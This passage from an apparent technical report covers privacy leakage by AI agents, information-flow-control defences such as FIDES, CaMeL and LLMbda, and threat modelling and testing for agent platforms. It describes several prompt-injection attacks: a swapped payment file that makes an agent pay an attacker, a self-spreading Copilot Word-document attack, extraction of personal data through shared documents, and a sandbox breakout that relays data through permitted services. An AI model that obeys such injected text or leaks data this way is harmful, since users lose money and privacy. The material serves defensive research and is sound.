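As with repeated attacks, a small chance of failure in each message adds up with use. Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much personal information GPT-5 revealed as the number of tasks grew. After one task, it had revealed 0.1% of a person's facts in a setting where it should have withheld them. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times.

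Repeated runs add fewer new leaks when the same tasks leak each time. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run. If the runs were independent, five of them would have produced at least one leak in about 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675^5), but the actual figure was 46.0%. Most tasks evidently leak either often or hardly ever, as with the attack benchmarks. A company that tests its assistant before release can therefore find many of the leak-prone tasks in a handful of runs. Those runs may still miss some of the facts that the assistant could leak, since GPT-5 revealed different facts in *CIMemories* when it received the same request again.

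### Telling an agent to be careful

Studies disagree about how well it works to tell an agent to respect privacy. *PrivacyLens* found prompt engineering ineffective. In *CIMemories*, models given privacy instructions tended to share everything or nothing. But Zharmagambetov and colleagues greatly reduced leakage, with little effect on task completion, by using a system prompt that asked the model to reason about privacy first.

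Goel and Gurevych had the best results, testing three instructions on three models. The first was to use only the fields the task required. The second was to apply four checks, including whether an item was necessary and suitable for the recipient. The third was, before writing, to name the recipient and what that recipient should know. Average leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents included the necessary information 16 to 23 percentage points more often.

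The difference is probably due partly to the instructions. A general warning gives a model a reason to say less but doesn't help it choose what to share, as naming the recipient does. The task also matters, since *CIMemories* often required a choice between closely related facts. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared most of the financial details the office needed, along with some it didn't need. Goel and Gurevych tested newer models on smaller sets of facts. Even so, their best instruction left a leak in about one attempted scenario in six, so the support employee would still need to read the message before it went to the trainer.

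### Facts that no single record contains

All these tests assume that someone can mark each fact in advance as suitable or unsuitable. That fails when the sensitive fact emerges only after an assistant combines several harmless ones. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In one session, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another, she mentions the code she used to book it. A third includes a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these reveal that she will attend counselling there on that date. If she later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

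The researchers built 288 such cases and checked that no single session revealed the secret. They ran the cases through six memory systems, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers. The model had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received all the earlier sessions in full.

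Yang and colleagues also removed the names and codes that connected the records, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the memory system MemGPT, and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another, A-Mem. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between facts, which a reviewer checking each fact separately would miss. The study's main limitation is that all its models were fairly small and most completed only a minority of the tasks, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

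The usual method of data minimisation doesn't account for what fields can reveal in combination. Webber recommends judging every field an agent can access before the company deploys it. A procurement agent, for example, may need a supplier's risk score but not the files of its lawsuits. This works well for the lawsuit files, but a date, a code and a public directory would each pass the review. The company would also have to consider which fields the assistant can see together, and a general assistant can see nearly all of them.

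Limiting which records a model receives together can make it less useful. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the most relevant record, disclosure fell to zero, but with A-Mem the share of completed tasks dropped from 20.1% to 13.2%. Filtering the finished answer instead almost eliminated disclosure. It also raised task completion, mainly because some tasks required the answer to omit unrelated personal details.

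Goel and Gurevych also tried a filter, with much worse results. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs with all the necessary information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Their filter had no information about the task and deleted much that the recipient needed, whereas the filter in the memory study had information about what each task permitted. A check on outgoing text apparently has to take the message's purpose into account. It also acts only on disclosure, so by the time it removes a sentence about counselling, the model has already made the inference, and data-protection law covers that processing too.

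### What regulators expect of agents

European regulators have begun to apply existing rules to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a short commentary in January 2026, and Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, followed with guidance on 18 February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the AEPD as the first European authority to issue such detailed guidance on agents. According to Hahn and Alva, the ICO wants agents to process information for clear purposes and considers the choice of databases an agent can access fundamental to data minimisation.

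According to the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, when a company hands a task to an agent, the agent may process more types of data, about more people and for new purposes, and more organisations may end up with copies. The AEPD stresses that these changes depend on how the company configures the agent and are not inherent to agents. The company decides how much freedom the agent has, and it must ensure that every subtask is necessary, even when a model devises them. It must also design and document the data flows and identify each outside party involved.

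The last duty is awkward for a system that chooses its data flows while it runs. Navaie warns that static controls fail when an agent calls a service that the company's data-protection assessment didn't cover. A company can still document every possible flow. The office assistant has twenty routes between its five systems, which is a manageable list as long as anyone who adds a connector also updates it. The list would show where data can go, but the company would still need to record why data went there each time.

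The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, has concentrated on related subjects. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft for public consultation, cover the collection of training data. Under the draft, companies should set precise criteria before collecting anything and filter out what they do not need. In its annual report, the EDPB (2026) also promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the EU's AI Act fits with data-protection law.

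Enforcement may come sooner than further guidance. On 4 December 2026, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about agents and the training of related models. The commission is the lead EU supervisor for those companies. The proposed changes to the GDPR were still not final in October, so companies have to plan on the current wording.

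### How much data is necessary

Businesses and regulators agree that data minimisation applies to AI, but disagree on how much it restricts companies. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton that is partly funded by more than 85 member companies, set out the industry's reading in December 2025. It argues that the law limits companies to necessary data, which need not be a small amount (CIPL, 2025). On this reading, a company may be able to use millions of facts if each serves a legitimate purpose, but not even one that the purpose doesn't require. For example, a company building a recruitment tool may need data on candidates' race and gender to check the tool for bias.

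This is a sound reading of the GDPR, which requires that data be necessary but sets no limit on volume. CIPL notes that data-protection authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein take a similar view. The think tank also accepts that there are limits. It cites a decision by the French regulator, the CNIL, to refuse a pharmaceutical company access to the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a prostate-cancer study. Most of those patients did not have the disease.

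CIPL argues that purpose limitation should not be absolute. It reasons that developers of general-purpose AI can't foresee every beneficial use, so the law should leave room for compatible uses that emerge later. Hahn and Alva take the opposite approach, although they do not address CIPL directly. They see "no AI exceptionalism" in regulators' actions and want companies to turn each purpose into technical limits on the tools, data and memories an agent can use.

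The two sides are partly talking about different stages. CIPL is mostly concerned with training, where a developer may not know which data will prove useful until the model has learned from it. There is much less uncertainty once an employee has made a request. The message to the trainer needs a name, a reference, two dates and an address. Under CIPL's own test, processing is unnecessary if the company could achieve the same result with less personal data, so fetching the other 38 fields of the customer's record would fail that test.

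It is harder to decide which purpose the data must be necessary for. Telling the trainer about a new date requires very little data, but if the purpose is to give employees a helpful assistant, the company can argue for keeping the whole mailbox available, because someone may ask about any of it. US state laws take both approaches. According to CIPL, several states measure necessity against the purposes a business has disclosed, but Maryland measures it against the specific product or service the consumer requested. For a general assistant, a test based on each request gives much more protection, but it requires software that can work out what data each request needs. Noyan's experiment with task-based permissions showed how often such software withholds something useful.

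### Purposes for trained models

Conversations with an assistant can also become training data. The AEPD mentions retraining language models as one unrelated purpose an outside service might use a company's data for. Deleting the conversations doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and someone can use the model for a purpose the customers never heard about. Roemmich and colleagues imagine a customer's angry exchange with a support chatbot later influencing a model that ranks job candidates.

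*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a 2024 paper by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, argues that the GDPR leaves a gap here. In their example, a university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered for medical research, and the researchers anonymised both the recordings and the model. The GDPR generally does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital could sell the model to an insurance company, which could run it on calls from people applying for cover. The law would apply to the insurer's use of those calls, but applicants who refused consent might not get insurance.

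Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close the gap. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data is anonymous. The proposal would also require developers to register with a supervisory authority any model that carries a high risk of harmful reuse. The rules would protect people who do not appear in the training data, such as the insurance applicants.

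The proposal fits a diagnostic model well because the model's training data has one clear origin. A general language model learns from text written for many different reasons, so applying the first rule would mean either prohibiting the model or accepting a purpose too broad to restrict anything. CIPL suggests treating the training of such a model as a purpose in its own right, separate from the applications that companies build on it. This would permit the training but give little guidance on reuse. The software company would have a simpler case if it trained a model on its own support conversations, because it knows what it told customers when it collected the conversations.

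## Enforcing boundaries outside the model

A company may know why it collected a customer's data, but that purpose limits how an AI assistant uses the data only if software enforces it after the assistant has read the data. Access control no longer applies by then, and training makes good behaviour likely but does not guarantee it. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation, and checks them before the system releases data or takes an action. Ordinary code outside the model performs this check, so it runs even if untrusted text has manipulated the model.

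### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. Each value has two labels. The confidentiality label records who may learn the value, and in the simplest version is either "public" or "secret". The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and is either "trusted" or "untrusted".

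The labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, so secret ranks above public and untrusted above trusted. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A result takes the join of its inputs' labels.

| Text | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Email from an outsider | Public | Untrusted |
| Customer's record | Secret | Trusted |
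| Summary of both | Secret | Untrusted |

Suppose the office assistant writes this summary and the model then tries to send it to the outsider. Costa and colleagues describe two policies, either of which would block this. One allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Neither policy requires detecting an injection, but a harmless email would lead to the same result.

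With only the confidentiality policy, an attacker couldn't obtain secrets but could still make the assistant delete files. If only the integrity policy were in place, outsiders couldn't cause the assistant to release a secret, though it could still release one without their influence.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two labels is then the list of people who appear on both. This solves the earlier problem of a summary that draws on a personnel file and a legal file, because only people in both departments may read the summary.

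Reader lists can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's inbox holds sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once an assistant has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read its reply, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could send him the reply.

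### One model plans and another reads

The simplest way to apply labels is to keep a single label for the entire context window. The harness then has to treat every tool call as influenced by everything in the window. After the assistant opens one outside email, the integrity policy blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session.

In 2023, Willison proposed the "dual LLM" pattern as a way around this. Suppose the support employee asks the AI to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to her manager.

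1. The planning model, which has seen only her request, calls the mail tool.
2. The harness stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model the variable's name, without the text.
3. The planning model asks a second model to summarise the variable. This reading model has no tools.
4. The harness stores the summary in another variable.
5. The planning model calls the sending tool, with the manager as recipient and the second variable as the message. The harness fills in the text.

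An instruction hidden in an email therefore reaches only a model that can't act on it. As in a parameterised query, the system fixes the command before it inserts the outside value. An attacker can still influence the summary, for instance by making the reading model return an empty one.

The pattern also fails when the next step depends on an email's contents. If the employee asks the assistant to create a calendar event for any meeting request it finds, the planning model needs information about whether the email contains one.

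### CaMeL and FIDES

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system in which a planning model writes a program from the user's request. The program can contain conditions and loops, so its actions can depend on data that the planning model never reads. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value, and checks a policy before sensitive tool calls.

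CaMeL aims to stop outside text from adding steps to the plan or sending data where the policy forbids it. Its protection depends on an honest user, correct labels and policies, and an interpreter that tracks every flow. According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. It hides a tool result only if adding it would make the context window's label more restrictive, so the planning model can read trusted, public results directly.

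For the calendar task, FIDES can limit the reading model to answering yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting. The planning model sees that answer, and the reading model then puts the meeting's details into a variable for the calendar tool. An outsider can influence the answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and refuse free text.

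FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", meaning that secret data cannot flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could infer from timing or from which tools the agent called. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because a stronger one would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They assume that the user's messages, the system text and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

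They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

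Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without label checks. With the checks, they never succeeded against either, so FIDES mainly helps by letting the agent complete more tasks under the same checks. In a simple average across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with checks completed 42%, and FIDES with checks completed 50%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

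Some of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity policy forbids.

CaMeL can also prevent an agent from completing many of its tasks. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, ran it on AgentDojo with Kimi-K2.5, a newer model. The attack success rate fell from 8.32% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.06% to 43.47%.

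### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose a program sends an email only if a customer's balance is above a certain amount. Even if the email contains nothing confidential, the recipient can infer from its arrival that the balance is above that amount. CaMeL blocks this by applying the condition's label to every step that depends on the condition. *SPA* (2026) does the same for conditions and loops in its agents' plans, and covers untrusted data as well as secrets.

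Garby and colleagues found a case that CaMeL misses, based on an example that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. A program sets a public variable, then changes it only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. But the unchanged value still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send that value out.

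The loop that lets CaMeL try again after an error can also leak data, because it runs outside the label-tracking interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A six-digit code holds about 20 bits, so leaking one would take roughly 20 attempts.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda to rule out such gaps. It is a small programming language for agents in which every step of a computation carries labels forward. They proved a property called noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean and covers the actual interpreter that calls the model. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

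A program in LLMbda can declare untrusted data trustworthy only with an explicit `endorse` instruction, which a reviewer can search for. Endorsing data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

The researchers also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori. Its planning model tests each program in an artificial environment before running it on real data, so errors caused by real data can't influence the plan. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeated three times with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% with its checks always on. CaMeL completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points, so the gap between 75% and 66.7% may be due to chance.

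Attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs against Randori, across three models. But in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, a plan written in advance would never contain the tool call the attacker needed. Much of the near-perfect score therefore comes from separating planning from reading, rather than from the label checks.

Separation alone also doesn't stop every attack. When CaMeL was given a task that required following a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file. With policy checks off, this allowed an attack to succeed.

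### Influence that survives rewording

Conservative labels treat every input as an influence, so they can't show which web page caused a leak. Older tracking tools for conventional software follow exact values, which a language model rarely preserves. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of influence that these tools miss. The model may reword outside text, the text may change which tool the model chooses even though none of its words are carried over, or the agent may save the text and use it in a later session.

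NeuroTaint works from an agent's log. It builds a graph of where each piece of text entered and where it went, including into memory. For each sensitive tool call, it first checks whether the call's contents match earlier outside text in meaning. If they don't, it replaces the outside text with neutral text and estimates whether the agent would still have made the call.

On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the three kinds of influence it was designed to find. FIDES also flags any route from an outside source to a sensitive tool, so it counts harmless research reports as flows. But the test did expose a real weakness in FIDES, which lost its labels when a session ended. Labels have to be saved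 with an agent's memories, or a poisoned note will be treated as trusted text when the agent recalls it.

NeuroTaint examines logs after the fact, so it can't block a message. It suits investigations, provided nobody has altered the logs. Wang and colleagues found that few published systems report any protection against such tampering.

### Labels that spread until everything stops

In a long task, labels accumulate until the policy blocks most actions, a problem known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. The simulated agents, which used no language model, divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among themselves. Some calls returned sensitive data, and the researchers measured the share of calls that ran with a sensitive label.

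Direct links between agents helped, because data that passes through an intermediary leaves its label there. Using more agents also helped, but if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor grows from ten with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents further reduced the spread of labels. Even with ideal links, labels spread to calls, which could then be refused. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

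*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels in almost all the attacks, but a check that relies on its estimates no longer gives an absolute guarantee. Deciding which parts of a context window to label separately is a related open challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

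*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far labels spread. When an agent needs to read an outside email, the harness opens a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy becomes untrusted and can return only a value in a fixed format, while the original conversation keeps its label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also isolates the agent that reads untrusted text, but lets it keep some tools because the label check restricts what it can do afterward.

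If APPA still has to refuse a call, it lists ways to proceed, such as an approval that covers only that call or an approved program that removes confidential details. Agents using it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. This result applies only to the policies and attacks tested. The corresponding author works at Archestra, a vendor in this field.

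### Who declares data safe

Useful work often requires releasing data that the labels say must stay private. The support employee can't answer a customer without sending something from the company's records. A person or program has to approve sending specific data to a specific person, and that decision can become the weakest part of the system.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) tested an agent that relied on its own model to decide when to share personal information. A prompt told the model to get consent before answering requests for such information. Outsiders obtained it without making an obvious request. They invited the agent to contribute to a shared document, learned which facts were true from the entries it left in a list, or split the request and the disclosure between two channels. The agent leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive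 items, compared with at most 3.0% under earlier attacks.

The FlowSeal defence takes its labels from the mail and document systems' own ownership records, and code outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the agent has read protected data and the recipient isn't authorised, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the main model, leakage in the shared-document attack fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence.

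FlowSeal's proof holds only if the separate model never wrongly answers "safe". That model has a narrower task than the agent and doesn't see the conversation, which probably explains the low leakage. But it still judges text that an outsider may have influenced, and the tests excluded prompt injection.

A stricter approach is to limit what each release can do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of a test log that names a faulty file. Trusted code can check the file's path and let it fill the "file path" field of one tool call. The log can't determine which tool is called, mark the change as approved or trigger another attempt. In 400 coding episodes, agents completed 231 tasks safely, and no outside text gained authority that the policy hadn't given it. This approach suits fields with a checkable format, which a reply to a customer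 doesn't have.

### Letting a trained model move the boundary

Zhang and Lu argue that fixed boundaries exclude information an agent needs. In AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attacks, outside sources often contain legitimate instructions the agent has to follow. Zhang and Lu's system, ATrust, starts by trusting only the user's request. After each tool call, a small trained model divides the result into passages, keeps those the task needs, and adds them to the trusted material it uses to judge the next result. It would keep a verification code the task requires and discard an irrelevant instruction, whether or not the instruction was malicious.

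The table shows results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. AuthGraph is a competing defence.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.19% | 37.02% | 45.00% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 2.00% | 31.00% | 37.00% |
| ATrust | 3.61% | 46.20% | 43.33% |

CaMeL's perfect security has no practical value here because the agent completed no tasks. ATrust barely reduces the ordinary work the agent completes, but attackers can weaken its learned boundary. The attack success rate rose from 3.61% to 12.11% when Zhang and Lu added a sentence asserting that the outside sources were trustworthy, and to 8.26% when they used an automated method to refine the attacks.

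GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, is also an easy model to attack. On the same benchmark, attacks on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 11.65% of the time without any defence, which leaves less for ATrust to improve. A company could use ATrust to filter what its assistant reads while keeping a fixed rule for payments and public posts.

### False content that breaks no rule

Labels record where text came from, not whether it is true. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file's contents in advance, as the task required, so the agent paid the attacker.

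Without `endorse`, the label check blocks both this attack and the legitimate version of the task. Removing `endorse` reduced the share of banking tasks that Randori completed with Qwen3.7-plus from 75% to 62.5%. CaMeL's developers had seen the same kind of payment attack in their own tests and considered it outside what their system tries to prevent.

A person who knows the supplier could catch the false payment if the harness showed her the recipient and the source of the details. This check works less well for an omission, such as an urgent email left out of a summary, because she has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

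### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

Label checks protect only the routes that pass through them. If the office assistant can run code, a program it writes could open a network connection directly. The harness would check the request to run the program but not what the program sent. A sandbox prevents this by restricting which files and network connections the program can reach. A limit on outgoing traffic, usually a firewall or proxy, blocks connections to any destination that isn't on a permitted list.

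Conventional boundaries like these work whatever the model does, but they are coarse. A firewall that permits a destination can't distinguish a lunch menu from a customer's record, and neither control tracks what has entered the context window. These boundaries are most useful for forcing all outgoing data through tools whose labels the harness checks.

Researchers got around Copilot's limits by breaking out of its code sandbox and using Teams and Bing, both permitted sites, as relays. A list of permitted destinations should therefore exclude any service that forwards requests for others.

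Microsoft recommends combining the two kinds of control by treating a link to any unlisted site as a public channel. The office assistant could then open an unfamiliar web page at the start of a task, but not after it had read a customer's record.

### Products and the rules they need

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have begun to ship information-flow control, mostly as experimental features. On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents.

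| Product | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Labels content from public repositories public and untrusted, and content from private ones private and trusted | A developer must turn it on; each result gets a single label |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant | Keeps one label for the context window and checks it before some GitHub tool calls | Experimental; doesn't yet support other MCP servers |
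| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels data, checks policies and offers separate planning and reading models | Experimental; unlabelled tools count as trusted and public |

GitHub's rule for private repositories is convenient but risky, because an employee may paste a customer's bug report into one. The rule would then treat the customer's text as trusted, as it would have treated the outsider's text in SalesBleed.

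Developers also have to write much of the policy by hand. To add a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, they must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out the labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests deriving some of this information from the tools' annotations, but a malicious server can supply false annotations.

Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted by default, which makes omissions dangerous. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads outside email, every email counts as trusted and the integrity check passes. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. APPA already has a safer rule, which marks such data as unknown and blocks any later action that depends on the missing label.

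Neither of Microsoft's announcements includes measurements from real use, such as how often the checks stop legitimate work or how often users approve a blocked action without reading the warning. Shim and colleagues came closer to real use by running FlowSeal on an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services. In the attack that used a list of true and false entries, leakage was 34.7% with an existing defence and zero with FlowSeal, but the researchers chose both the tasks and the attacks.

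## Threat modelling, testing and incident response for AI platforms

A label check does not protect a crossing that the developers overlooked. In a secure development lifecycle (SDL), the team uses threat modelling to find the crossings. It then tests its checks, decides whether to release the product and fixes what it missed. A language model changes each of these stages.

### Requirements and design

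Testers can check a payroll program against a list of what it should do, but nobody can write such a list for the office assistant, because its tasks arrive one request at a time. In a post on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to decide which actions a system should never take. The software company could require that no customer's record appears on the public forum, whoever asks. Code can enforce that rule, and testers can try to break it.

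The earlier diagram showed the assistant as one circle with five arrows in and five out. The redrawn version splits that circle into the harness and the model because the boundary between them is the most important one. The harness is ordinary software that the company can inspect, and it stays in the employee's trust zone. The model goes outside that zone, as if a stranger might have written everything it produces. Hernan and colleagues treated the salespeople's laptops the same way when they removed all the detail from that side of their diagram.

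In a threat model, the context window is a data store with its own trust boundary, because any text in it can influence any output. Each subagent has its own window and therefore its own boundary. The harness writes to each window, and every tool call crosses from the model back to the harness. The STRIDE categories apply to each of these crossings much as they did in 2006.

| Crossing | Main threat | Check |
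|---|---|---|
| Connector to context window | Tampering: a stranger's text changes the task | The harness records the source and labels the text |
| Model to harness | Elevation of privilege: a stranger's text uses the employee's rights | Code compares the tool call with the task's permissions and the window's labels |
| Harness to forum, mail or web | Information disclosure | Code checks that every recipient may read the data |
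| Context window to memory | Tampering that lasts into later sessions | The harness saves the labels with the note |
| Main agent to subagent | Spoofing: a stranger's request arrives as the user's | The harness passes on the labels and the original sources |
| Model to employee | Tampering: a false or incomplete answer | No complete check, though the harness can show the sources |

Repudiation is a threat at every crossing, so the harness has to log each step.

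Microsoft calls the software that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary" and says many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. The forum leak fits that description, since both login checks worked. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* asks teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. It also lists drawbacks, including slower responses, more complex software and time spent on reviews and approvals.

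Security teams often rank risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's post argues that this fails for very large systems, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide. It recommends ranking risks by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. But the formula would rank such a risk correctly if the team multiplied impact by the expected number of failures per day instead of the likelihood of failure in a single interaction. A better reason to distrust likelihood is that an attacker can raise it by trying more often.

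### Testing the code and testing the model

Treating the model as untrusted lets developers test much of the system with conventional software tests. A tester can replace the model with a short program that always requests a forbidden action, such as posting a customer's record on the forum. If the harness carries out the request, the test fails, and a developer can look for the faulty code. The result doesn't depend on how well any model resists injections, so it remains valid when the company changes models. The same kind of test works for sandboxes and output filters, and could have exposed the flaw in the Copilot filter, which removed images only after the browser had requested them.

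The model needs a different kind of test because it can respond differently to the same input. Testers have to repeat each attack and report an attack success rate, and even a rate of zero leaves some doubt. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

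*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,290 | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If hostile text reached the office assistant six times a day and attacks had a true success rate of 2.3%, one would succeed about every seven working days, even though the assistant had passed all 129 trials.

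The number of trials in a security test depends on whether each scenario or each attempt counts as one. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with safeguards covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and found no successful attacks. If each scenario counts as one trial, attackers with ten attempts might still breach up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives a bound ten times lower, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the bound based on scenarios is safer.

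### Why the real rate may be higher

The formula also requires the trials to represent what the system will face. Testers usually write scenarios around attacks they know, so their sample may leave out whole kinds of task. Even a random sample can miss a weakness that an attacker would find. Suppose 1% of the assistant's possible tasks are easy to attack. A random sample of 129 tasks would have a 27% chance of including none of them (0.99^129). An attacker who could target 200 tasks would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that is easy to attack, and could then exploit it repeatedly.

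Earlier trials also become less relevant when an attacker adapts to a repair. Håkon Måløy's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an attack that spreads through Word documents. An employee gives Copilot an outside document as source material for a report. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses the report as a source for another document, Copilot can repeat both steps without the attacker's original file.

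Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft released a first fix on 3 April. On 9 April he confirmed that his original wording no longer worked, but reproduced the attack the same day with a new task. Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, the attack worked and spread on GPT-5.6, the newest model available. A test suite containing only the original wording would have wrongly shown the attack as fixed in April.

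Testers can reduce but not eliminate this problem by keeping some attacks secret from the developers, writing new ones after each fix, and letting attackers see how the system responds.

### Release without a change to the code

Lipner and Howard wanted software to be nearly stable before its final security review. An AI platform may never reach that state. Microsoft acknowledges in its February 2026 post that model updates, new tools and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional reviews.

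| Change | What may be different | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often injections succeed, and which tools the model chooses | Repeated attacks on the whole system |
| New connector | Who can put text in, and where data can go | The diagram, the path count and tests of tools in combination |
| New tool description | When the model calls the tool, and perhaps what the tool does | A comparison with the approved description, then attacks that involve the tool |
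| New permission | What a hijacked agent can reach | The access review and tests of the harness |

These changes can happen without altering the application's code, so a review that starts only when a programmer submits code will miss them. A company could store the approved model version, tool descriptions and permissions in one file and have the harness compare them with the current ones each time it starts. If anything differed, the harness would block the affected tool until somebody had reviewed the change. This works only for changes the company can see, and a provider may update a model without changing the name its customers use.

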